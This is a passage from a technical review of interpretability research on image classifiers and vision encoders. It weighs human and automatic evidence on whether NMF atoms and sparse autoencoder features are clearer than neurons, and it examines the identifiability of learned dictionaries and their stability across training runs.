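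The advantage of K-means clusters over neurons is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index gives higher scores to groups of visually similar images. K-means groups images with similar activations, and in an early layer these images are likely to have similar colours and textures, so the clusters will score well almost by design. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and neurons in untrained networks, so at least part of the advantage must come from regularities in the images and the network's architecture rather than from anything the classifier has learned.

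### Neurons and NMF atoms compared by people

The most direct evidence comes from Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026). They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each participant did 40 trials of the two-choice task and saw either only neurons or only learned atoms.

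The researchers chose 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet-50 and 80 from 11 layers of VGG16, and paired each neuron with an atom. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT, which is based on NMF, to find ten atoms in the whole layer's activations for those images. They kept the atom that was most often the strongest of the ten. For a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, the chosen atom would be a cat atom if most of the 300 images showed cats. They did not select atoms for looking clear or for affecting the prediction, either of which would have favoured the atoms.

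Colin and colleagues' first experiment exposed a flaw in the task. If a neuron responds to fish scales, the images that activate it strongly all show fish, while the images that activate it least might show dogs. A participant can then choose the new picture of a fish without noticing the scales. In the other two experiments, they took the weakly activating reference images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, so the participant would compare fish with fish. If there were too few such images, they used a broader category.

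| Network | Category control | Neurons | NMF atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Atoms did better than neurons in all three experiments, and each difference was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about ±1.5 percentage points for each figure. On ResNet-50, the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points with the category control, which suggests that guessing by category had helped more with neurons than with atoms. But the two experiments used different participants, so some of the change may be due to chance.

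These accuracies understate the difference because guessing alone gives 50 per cent. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, accuracies of 85.1 and 76.2 per cent mean that they recognised it in about 70 and 52 per cent of trials, respectively.

The true guessing rate may be higher than 50 per cent. In the later study *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each neuron's range, which carry little information about it. Participants should have done no better than chance, but they were right in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They could apparently rule out one of the two images because it resembled the weakly activating ones. If the guessing rate was 60 per cent,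 the 78.8 per cent for neurons in the first experiment would mean that participants recognised the pattern in 47 per cent of trials, not 58. Nobody measured the guessing rate for atoms or for the version with the category control, so the size of the atoms' advantage is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest.

### Importance, depth and the ranking of networks

An atom could be easy to recognise but irrelevant to the classifier. To check this, Colin and colleagues measured each unit's importance with gradient-times-input, over the 300 images that activated the unit most. Atoms and neurons did not differ significantly in importance on ResNet-50, and atoms were slightly more important on VGG16. People's better performance with atoms is therefore not explained by the atoms being clear patterns that the network ignored.

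Participants' accuracy with atoms also tended to rise with layer depth. The correlation was 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16, both significant. For neurons it was 0.09 and 0.24, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a dictionary grows with depth. This is plausible, because later layers represent more complex concepts, but the figures support it only weakly. One correlation can be significant and another not without the difference between them being significant, and with about 80 units of each kind, a gap like the one between 0.38 and 0.24 could easily arise by chance.

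The choice of units also changed which network looked more interpretable. With neurons, participants did about equally well on the two networks, and an earlier automated study had ranked VGG16 above ResNet-50. With atoms, participants did better on ResNet-50 (85.1 per cent) than on VGG16 (81.5 per cent). Comparing networks by their neurons alone may therefore measure how closely their concepts align with individual neurons rather than how understandable those concepts are.

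Colin and colleagues attribute the reversal to superposition, which they think is stronger in ResNet-50. Their evidence is a measure of how closely an atom d lines up with a single neuron in a layer of p neurons:

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the atom's weights and ‖d‖₂ is its length. An atom with all its weight on one neuron scores 1, and an atom with equal weights on every neuron scores 0. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

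These figures show that ResNet-50's atoms are spread over more neurons, but this can happen without superposition. The fur-and-wheel layer has no superposition, yet its fur direction (2,1) has an alignment of only about 0.18. The reversal in the ranking is based on people's accuracy, so it holds whether or not superposition explains it.

### One atom in place of a neuron

Colin and colleagues acknowledge several limits. When they looked through the trials, they found the category control had only partly worked. They tested only two networks, both convolutional. They also learned a separate small dictionary for each neuron, and say future work should test atoms from a dictionary for the whole layer.

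The use of separate dictionaries matters most for choosing between neurons and atoms. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, an atom for cats alone will look more coherent, but it explains only part of what the neuron does. Explaining the rest requires the car atom and perhaps several others. The experiment compared one neuron with one atom, but a user has to choose between one confusing neuron and a list of clearer atoms. The other nine atoms were not tested. Colin and colleagues expected some of them to contain only noise, because they deliberately chose more atoms than they thought a neuron would need.

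The strongly activating reference images also came from the top 150 of 50,000, so the experiment shows that people can recognise what makes an atom most active. It doesn't show whether weaker activations mean the same thing. For example, a "dog" unit that never responds to huskies could still score very well in this test.

### Can people recognise SAE features?

An SAE usually learns thousands of atoms for a whole dataset, which is harder than learning ten for the images that most activate a single neuron. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested people on such features in six vision transformers. Two are classifiers trained on labelled images, and the other four are general vision encoders (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP).

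The researchers trained an SAE on each network, with ten times as many units as the layer has neurons. For each of 559 images from different ImageNet categories, they selected the three features that contributed most to the prediction of a linear classifier on top of the network. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic picture. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, while others described the feature in their own words.

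The score for a click depends on how the activation there ranks within the image. The place with the strongest activation scores 1, the weakest scores 0, and a place with average activation scores 0.5. Suppose a feature is active in a small area, so that 80 per cent of the image is below the average. A click at the 90th percentile is then halfway from the average to the top and scores 0.75. A random click would score 0.35 on average, so 0.5 is better than guessing in this case. However, someone who always clicked on the main object might exceed 0.5 without understanding the feature.

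The median score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 86 for the larger classifier and 80.3 for the smaller one. CLIP and DINOv3 scored just under 80, while SigLIP and DINOv2 scored about 71. Participants also agreed more with one another when describing the larger classifier's features than when describing any encoder's. People can evidently recognise many SAE features, especially in networks trained to classify. The features tested were the most important ones for each image, so the results may not extend to the thousands that contribute little.

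Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their click scores. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, at 3.68 out of 5, although these had the lowest click scores. A reader who feels sure of a concept after looking at a grid of top images may be similarly overconfident.

This study used SAEs on the premise that neurons are polysemantic. It had no condition with neurons, so its results cannot establish that SAE features are easier to recognise than neurons.

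### Matching features to annotated attributes

Human experiments are too slow to test every unit in a large dictionary, so researchers have developed automatic scores. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use labels that people have already attached to images in two datasets. CUB has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as wing colour or breast pattern, and COCO has labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. The team trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units on CLIP's and DINOv2's activations for these images.

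Network Dissection compares regions within images, but this method only asks whether a unit is active for an image at all. Its precision is the share of images activating the unit that have the attribute. Its recall is the share of images with the attribute that activate the unit. The matching score combines them:

F₁ = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A single unit may score poorly because of feature splitting. Suppose 100 birds have a striped breast. One unit is active for 50 of them and for no other birds, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F₁ is 0.67. A second unit is active for 40 of the remaining striped birds and for 10 birds without stripes. If activity in either unit counts as a detection, precision, recall and F₁ are all 0.9.

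Klotz and colleagues build such groups one unit at a time. They pick the unit that best matches the attribute, set aside the images it covers, and pick the unit that best matches the rest. They stop when adding another unit no longer helps or, in most of their tests, when the group has three units. The groups consistently matched attributes better than single units did.

A match may still result from a coincidence in the dataset. For example, most photographs of sports balls in COCO might show tennis, so a unit for tennis courts could pass as a ball detector. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. For instance, they gave a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

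The perturbation score measures whether the matched units switch on and off as they should:

score = Δadd − Δrem.

Δadd is the average change in the group of units matched to the attribute the edit added, counting +1 if the group switches on and −1 if it switches off. Δrem is the same average for the attribute the edit removed. If the units for "spotted" switch on in 60 per cent of pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 50 per cent, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is Δadd − Δrem = 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

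### A check that common scores fail

An interpretability score should at least distinguish a trained SAE from one with random weights. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Without training, their matching score was clearly lower and their perturbation score was almost zero.

Three scores from earlier research did not pass this check. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another, was similar for trained, untrained and random SAEs. A score based on a predictor trained to relate units to attributes failed on the birds but not on the everyday scenes. A third score, which measures whether images keep the same neighbours in the new representation, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The monosemanticity score was designed for individual units, though, and Klotz and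 colleagues averaged it over a whole dictionary.

Chance matches also inflate their matching score. An untrained SAE scores higher as it gets larger, because a few of its thousands of random units will happen to fit an attribute. They correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

### Why larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

Even after this correction, a higher matching score did not guarantee a higher perturbation score. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for the bird images, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 units, while the perturbation score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, both scores rose at first, but the perturbation score declined in the largest dictionaries for most types of SAE.

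Subtracting the untrained score removes chance matches but not those caused by real correlations in the data. A larger dictionary can include more specific units, such as one for a single species of sparrow. If this species always has a striped breast, its unit matches "striped breast" with perfect precision. But when the image generator removes the stripes, the unit stays active because the picture still shows the same sparrow. This explanation is an inference, but it fits an example from COCO. The four images that most activated the unit matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball.

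The decline was milder with DINOv2 than with CLIP, and Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv2 responded best at the largest dictionary sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, which is reasonable for CLIP but not a general rule.

A linear detector trained for each attribute directly from the labels matched the attributes considerably better than the SAE units did. The activations therefore contain attribute information that is not available from a few SAE units. This is a reason to prefer labelled directions for concepts that somebody has thought to label. However, the matching score has the same weaknesses as the labels. A clear unit for a concept the annotators left out gets no credit, and a correct unit scores lower when an annotation is wrong.

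### Explaining a unit and then predicting it

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapt a test from research on language models. The test does not need a list of attributes. They divide each image into a grid of 16 patches and caption each patch with a captioning model. A language model receives the captions for five images that strongly activate a unit, along with the unit's activation at each patch, and generates an explanation of what the unit responds to. It then receives captions for ten other images, five of them random, and uses the explanation to predict the unit's activations. The auto-interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

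The captions carry useful information. For one SAE, the average score was 0.35, and shuffling the captions reduced it to about zero. But a unit can score badly because the captioner missed a texture or the language model guessed poorly, even if a person would recognise the pattern at once.

A small user study compared the language model's scores with people's. Sixteen participants explained two units, one for branches and one for water, and predicted their activations on 20 images. The researchers excluded six images on which the unit was inactive. On the other 14, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to very strong.

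The more basic problem is that the 14 points are images from just two units, both fairly easy to name. The study suggests that people and the language model find the same images difficult. It cannot show that units with high scores are clearer to people than units with low scores, which is what researchers use the score to judge.

### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated several scores for 27 combinations of SAE type, vision encoder and dataset. Reconstruction was good throughout, with an R² between 0.89 and 0.99. The auto-interpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The auto-interpretability and monosemanticity scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure, including reconstruction and sparsity. The researchers conclude that no single score of this kind can verify that SAE features are interpretable.

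The conclusion seems right, but some of the disagreement may come from how the SAEs were built and how the scores were calculated. In the L1 SAEs, about half of all units were active at once, so their activations were hardly sparse. In all six L1 SAEs trained on two of the encoders, the largest cosine between any two atoms was 0.2111, whatever the dataset. The same number of random directions would give about 0.2, so these atoms had probably barely moved from their random starting values. Even so, two of the six SAEs had an auto-interpretability score of 0.35, higher than the scores of matching-pursuit SAEs trained on the same activations.

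The monosemanticity score also depends heavily on how often a unit is active. Chiaburu and colleagues calculate it as

MS = (1 / n(n − 1)) · Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers all pairs of different images, aᵢ is the unit's activation for image i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images. The formula divides by the number of all pairs, not by the total weight of the active ones. Take 1,000 images and a unit that is fully active for ten almost identical ones. Its score is 90/999,000, or 0.00009. A unit that is fully active for all 1,000 images scores 0.3 if their average similarity is 0.3. The formula thus ranks a useless unit far above a precise one.

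The study makes only one comparison between SAE features and the original neurons, using DINOv2's activations for the bird photographs. In the final layer, the auto-interpretability score was 0.35 for the SAE and 0.28 for the neurons. The monosemanticity score was higher for the neurons, at 0.060 compared with 0.050 for the SAE, but its formula penalises units that are rarely active, so this is not good evidence against the SAE. The auto-interpretability result is more relevant, but it comes from one SAE with an L1 penalty, on a network that was not trained as a classifier.

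### How well can nearly random atoms do?

A high score does not show that the SAE has found meaningful directions if atoms that hardly differ from random ones can also get a respectable score. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They started each atom in a random direction, kept its cosine similarity with that direction at 0.8 or above, and trained the rest of the SAE as usual.

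A language model then wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict which text passages would activate the unit. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for units from the restricted SAEs and 90 per cent for units from fully trained SAEs, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The restricted SAEs also came close to the fully trained ones on reconstruction and on two tests of whether units correspond to known concepts.

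These SAEs were less random than they sound, because the restriction left them room to learn quite a lot. Their encoders learned freely, and the encoder determines when a unit is active, which is all that the description has to predict. The atoms also had some freedom. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to a random direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to the random one, which is far above chance in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions.

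Korznikov and colleagues also froze the encoder at random values and trained only the thresholds and the atoms. About 30 per cent of these units still scored above 0.7. This is a more serious challenge because the patterns that activate each unit are almost entirely random. The result suggests that language is regular enough for some random directions to respond to something describable.

There is less evidence for images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, but only by looking at the images that activated their units. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer, while many in the other two were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE did much worse than trained ones, but a completely untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than one with only some of its parts held fixed.

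### NMF atoms and SAE features

The evidence that NMF atoms are easier to recognise than neurons comes from people's performance in an experiment on classifiers, not general encoders. A typical neuron in ResNet-50 or VGG16 is probably harder to recognise than the atom that best represents the images that activate it most. The experiment had no random baseline, such as atoms from an untrained network, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from what the classifier has learned and how much from grouping images that look alike. The importance check makes it unlikely that the atoms are irrelevant to the decision, but grouping by appearance could still account for some of their clarity.

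The evidence that SAE features are easier to recognise than neurons is mostly indirect. SAE features combine several neurons, as NMF atoms do, but they may not bring a similar gain, because an SAE has to divide a whole dataset among thousands of units, many of them rarely active, and the human experiments tested only features that mattered for a prediction. Most of the automatic tests used CLIP, DINOv2 or similar encoders. These tests may understate how clear a classifier's features would be, since *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that people recognised features more easily in a classifier than in encoders of the same size.

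The missing experiment is a fairly simple comparison of how easily people recognise neurons, SAE features and features from a partly random SAE, all taken from the same layer of one image classifier and selected in the same way. Including the partly random SAE would show whether training the dictionary makes its units easier to recognise, which a comparison with neurons alone cannot show.

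## Does the procedure find the same units twice, and are they the true ones?

A unit that people recognise easily may still be an accident of one run of the procedure. If a researcher trains the same SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed, and gets different dictionaries, the two dictionaries cannot both be the list of concepts the classifier uses. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore treats agreement between runs as a precondition for a dictionary being true.

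Agreement is not enough, though. PCA returns the same directions every time, yet in the fur-and-wheel layer both of them mix the two concepts.

### Why a perfect reconstruction leaves the axes open

Measure the amounts of fur and wheel from their averages, so that both can be negative, and call them f and w. The activation, also measured from its average, is f·(2,1) + w·(1,2). Now turn the codes through 45 degrees by defining

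u = (f + w)/√2 and v = (w − f)/√2.

Substituting these gives the same activation from a different dictionary:

f·(2,1) + w·(1,2) = u·(3,3)/√2 + v·(−1,1)/√2.

The new atoms mix fur and wheel, but their reconstruction error is also zero. If f and w are independent with the same Gaussian distribution, u and v are too. We then can't tell from the activations which dictionary is the true one.

With other distributions, u and v can be told apart from f and w. Suppose f and w are independent and each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Then u can reach its maximum of √2 only when f and w are both 1, which forces v to be 0. The codes u and v are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, so a method that looks for independent codes would reject them.

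This solution fails if the method may also use non-linear maps. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that two or more independent factors with any continuous distribution can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the distribution stays exactly the same. The scrambled factors could have produced the same images equally often, so a method that has only the images cannot identify the true set.

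Success is still possible under the theorem, but it depends on assumptions about both the method and the data, which Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

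Those models had to learn a whole representation from images. Learning a dictionary for a trained classifier is easier if the layer already represents the factors linearly, as some theory suggests classifiers do. The dictionary then only has to undo a linear mixture, and there are guarantees for that problem.

### When PCA and ICA recover the concepts

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) set out these guarantees in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* They assume that each image comes from K true factors z and that the layer's activation is a = Dz for some invertible matrix D. A method identifies the concepts if it always returns a matrix M for which Ma equals z, apart from the order and scale of the entries.

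PCA recovers the true factors if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions in the layer. Leemann and colleagues think the directions are unlikely to be perpendicular in practice, and those for fur and wheel are not.

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions whose codes are statistically independent. It works for any invertible D, so the fur and wheel directions need not be perpendicular. But the factors must be independent, and at most one can be Gaussian, for the reason the rotation example shows.

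Independence is a strong assumption to make about real concepts. In one of Leemann and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 misclassifies a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern because most of the jack-o'-lanterns in its training images have dark backgrounds. A user would want to separate darkness from lanterns here, but the two concepts are not independent.

### Separating concepts that occur together

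Leemann and colleagues solve this by looking at which pixels each concept changes instead of how often concepts occur. For example, an image might have four pixels, where more fur brightens the first two and more wheel brightens the last two. The first neuron, a₁ = 2·fur + wheel, has a sensitivity to the four pixels proportional to (2,2,1,1). The second, a₂ = fur + 2·wheel, has a sensitivity proportional to (1,1,2,2), so both neurons are sensitive to every pixel. The combination (2a₁ − a₂)/3 equals fur, and its sensitivity is proportional to (1,1,0,0). The combination that equals wheel has a sensitivity proportional to (0,0,1,1), so the two combinations have no pixel in common.

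Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) searches for an M that produces such non-overlapping sensitivities. The factors can be correlated, because a wheel changes the same pixels however often it appears with fur. The guarantee requires each true factor to affect its own pixels, which can differ from image to image. The network must also be insensitive to any change to the image that no factor could cause.

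A second method, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), requires only that the sensitivities be perpendicular, so it allows (1,1) and (1,−1) even though they share both pixels. It can therefore handle factors such as the colour and width of the same bar. But the relative strengths of the factors' effects must differ between at least two images. Otherwise, the method couldn't distinguish a sky made of "left" and "right" factors from one made of "upper" and "lower" factors.

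Leemann and colleagues found that DMA's directions aligned with the true factors up to 29 per cent better than the original axes, but they measured this on autoencoders, not classifiers. They used rendered scenes of simple objects and made pairs of factors correlate. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each direction predicts exactly one factor and each factor has one direction. The 29 per cent gain comes from one autoencoder, where the original axes scored 0.497 and DMA scored 0.641. ICA, the best older method, scored 0.574 there, so DMA improved on it by 12 per cent. DMA came first in 11 of 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair.

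They also trained a small classifier on the same scenes, with eight classes and a layer of six neurons.

| Correlation between two factors | Neurons | PCA | ICA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Strong | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Stronger | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Strongest | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

ICA scored highest by a wide margin when its assumption held. DMA scored highest in the other rows, but only by 0.02 to 0.03, about the size of the error bars. No method scored close to 1 when the factors were correlated. The neurons scored lowest in every row, tying with PCA in one, which is evidence against using neurons as units, though only from a tiny network.

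For a full-size classifier, the evidence is mostly visual. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise birds, one DMA direction sorted the photographs from black birds to white ones, and DMA's directions usually matched annotated attributes better than those of PCA or ICA. Nobody knows the true factors behind these photographs, so the directions could not be scored against them. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy their conditions strictly. For instance, a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel, including those that belong to other concepts.

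Their guarantees also require at least as many dimensions as factors, which rules out a dictionary with more atoms than neurons. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even in that case, under conditions that include a limit on how many appear in one activation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a large enough SAE can fully recover the true features in the extreme case where almost every activation contains only one feature, provided the features' directions also meet a condition on interference. If every image showed only fur, only a wheel or only stripes, for example, the activations would lie along three lines and there would be no mixtures to separate. But photographs usually contain many things, and a researcher cannot check such conditions without already knowing the features.

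### Pairing the atoms of two runs

Agreement between runs is much easier to measure than truth. The atoms of a dictionary have no fixed order, so the researcher first has to pair each atom of one run with an atom of the other. The usual stability score is the average cosine similarity under the best possible pairing:

stability = max over pairings π of (1/k) · Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′π(i)),

where k is the number of atoms. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing without trying them all. Identical dictionaries score 1. Unrelated directions in a large layer have cosines close to 0.

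An average score of 0.5 could mean that half of the atoms came back unchanged and the rest are unrelated, or that every atom has turned by 60 degrees. Results from language models are closer to the first case. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most pairs were either close matches or poor ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same pair, and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features in a small language model and 30 per cent in a much larger one. After nine runs on the small model, about 35 per cent of a run's features still appeared in no other run.

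The unshared features often looked sensible. A language model described one as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and used this description to predict where the feature was active, with 86.5 per cent accuracy. The feature's closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. Being easy to describe therefore does not mean that a feature will reappear in another run. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss function's many local optima, and conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but not the definitive one.

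Features that don't reappear across runs may not be pure noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on another language model. Features that almost never reappeared had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, but they occupied much the same subspace in each run, with different axes inside it. This is another case of the rotation problem, in which the data can determine a plane without determining any particular pair of directions in it.

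### Anchoring the atoms to the data

The best-known attempt to make runs agree in vision is the archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues. They first trained ordinary SAEs on the vision encoder DINOv2 four times with different seeds. Stability was only 0.54 for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, 0.71 for SAEs with an L1 penalty, and about 0.93 for the two variants of NMF.

Fel and colleagues suspected that SAE atoms are unstable because they may point anywhere, including where there are no data. An archetypal SAE therefore requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, which places it inside their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In matrix form,

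D = WC,

where each row of D is an atom, the rows of C are reference points, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The full dataset is far too large to serve as C, so Fel and colleagues used 32,000 centres from k-means clustering.

Suppose that C contains only (5,4), from an image with 2 of fur and 1 of wheel, and (4,5), from an image with the amounts reversed. Every atom then lies on the line between these points, which rules out (−1,1), the direction that no image shows. It also rules out the pure fur direction (2,1), because neither image shows fur alone. The relaxed version adds a small free term Λ, so that D = WC + Λ, and limits its length. An atom at (5,4) would need a Λ of length 1.34 to reach the fur direction. On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.93 and rebuilt the activations almost as well as a TopK SAE.

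Fel and colleagues also devised two tests of whether the atoms are true. One compares the dictionary with the weight vectors in a classifier's last layer. For each class, it finds the atom closest in direction to the class's weights, then averages these similarities across classes. On ResNet-50, TopK SAEs scored between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the number of atoms, and the best relaxed archetypal SAEs scored about 0.62. On ConvNeXt, the same relaxed version scored lower than TopK with 512 atoms (0.12 against 0.17) but much higher with 32,000 (0.56 against 0.17).

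The score a true dictionary should get on this test is unclear, because class weights measure evidence in an activation, while atoms describe what a concept adds to it. In the fur-and-wheel layer, the car score has weights (−1,2), and its only relevant atom is wheel, (1,2). Their cosine is 0.6, so a flawless dictionary would score 0.6 for this class, whereas an atom that copied the class weights would score 1 without explaining anything.

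The other test, which has a clearer right answer, uses collages of four different objects, such as gems, from a set of 9 to 20. The dictionary has as many atoms as there are kinds of object. The score for each object is the accuracy of the unit and threshold that best predict whether it is in the collage. On ResNet-50, average accuracy over 12 such datasets was 0.82 for TopK and 0.96 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. On DINOv2, the averages were 0.81 and 0.94.

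If all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" is right 56 per cent of the time with 9 kinds of object and 80 per cent with 20. Against that baseline, TopK's 0.82 is poor and 0.96 is a real improvement. However, Fel and colleagues gave the methods the correct number of concepts, which nobody knows for photographs.

### A shared starting point

In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung argue that the archetypal constraint doesn't cause the agreement between runs. Training starts with W as the identity matrix, so every atom begins as one of the k-means centres. Two runs with the same C therefore begin with identical dictionaries, while two ordinary SAEs begin with unrelated random ones. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs with different starts move closer together. Only stabilisation suggests that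 the data determine the result.

They tested this on Fel and colleagues' public example, which uses DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits. The most important comparison is with an ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the same centres but has no archetypal constraint. Distance is one minus the average cosine similarity of the paired atoms, so a lower distance means closer agreement.

| Training | Distance between runs | R² |
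|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

Runs agreed most closely with the shared start alone, and adding the constraint moved them further apart. The order was the same on a language model, where Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts. The constraint slowed convergence. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while for ordinary SAEs it fell to 0.17.

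They also object to how the score treats activations far from the origin. The vectors (10,1) and (10,−1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10,0), they point in opposite directions. Among the k-means centres for DINOv2, the average cosine was 0.30 before subtracting the mean and about 0 afterwards. Fel and colleagues say they standardised the activations, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

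Fel and colleagues also report a stable rank of 5.9 for their relaxed archetypal dictionary, compared with 142 for TopK, which suggests that the archetypal atoms have a lot in common. By the usual definition of stable rank, a single direction accounts for 17 per cent of the atoms' total squared length in the relaxed dictionary and 0.7 per cent in TopK. Such a shared component raises the cosine between any two atoms, though not to 0.93 by itself. The NMF dictionaries had similarly low stable ranks, so the same caution applies to their scores. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tested NMF separately, varying only the starting point and correcting for chance agreement. The median score was still 0.84, although individual units ranged from 0.23 to 0.995.

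The critique is convincing about the cause of the 0.93, but its evidence is narrow. The vision experiment covers one class of images and one group of settings, and the decisive test with random starts covers only one layer of one language model. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

The critique also does not affect the class-weight and collage results, because these do not depend on comparing runs. The k-means start may have improved those results too, and nobody seems to have run those tests on an ordinary SAE with the same start. It can't fully explain the collage results, since k-means alone reached only about 0.76. Brzozowski and Chung accept that tying atoms to real data may have other benefits, such as making the atoms easier to visualise.

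### Better agreement from independent starts

The 0.54 for TopK SAEs also depends on the training setup. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 from independent seeds too, and their dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84. They used about 4,100 atoms with 40 active, while Fel and colleagues used 2,000 with about 200 active. Nelson and colleagues also followed a recipe that starts the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder and adds a loss to prevent dead atoms, and they report that stability depends heavily on such choices. Having fewer active atoms may also have helped, because Paulo and Belrose found less agreement when more atoms were active.

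There is less evidence on actual classifiers. *FaCT* (2025) compared SAEs on DenseNet-121, a convolutional classifier, and found a stability of 0.76 in an earlier layer and 0.70 in a late one. These runs differed in the number of active atoms. They may have had the same random start, which would inflate the scores.

Two runs can also agree on the dictionary but use it differently, one coding the activation (3,3) as stripes and the other as fur plus wheel. Nelson and colleagues prove that some perfectly stable dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct equally well but activate different atoms. In their TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the sets of active atoms had an intersection over union of 0.52, or about 27 shared atoms out of 40. An explanation of a single image could therefore change noticeably from run to run even though the dictionaries look alike.

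They also give conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly identifiable. The reconstruction error must be low, and concepts must appear in enough different combinations. The atoms in use must also satisfy

(1 − δ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)·‖z‖²

for a small δ, where z is any code that uses only the atoms active in two typical activations. This prevents different combinations of those atoms from producing almost the same activation. Fur, wheel and stripes fail completely: 1 of fur plus 1 of wheel minus 3 of stripes is a non-zero code that gives an activation of zero.

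Allowing negative codes and penalising violations of this condition raised the overlap on DINOv2 from 0.52 to 0.59. A more powerful encoder made agreement almost perfect on artificial data, but on DINOv2 it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions and the lowest overlap, 0.36.

In language models too, good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether SAEs have learned the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million activations. Training on 5 million activations gave reconstruction close to the full SAE's, but only 2 per cent of the features matched. With 50 million, 29 per cent matched. A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may therefore stop long before the features stabilise.

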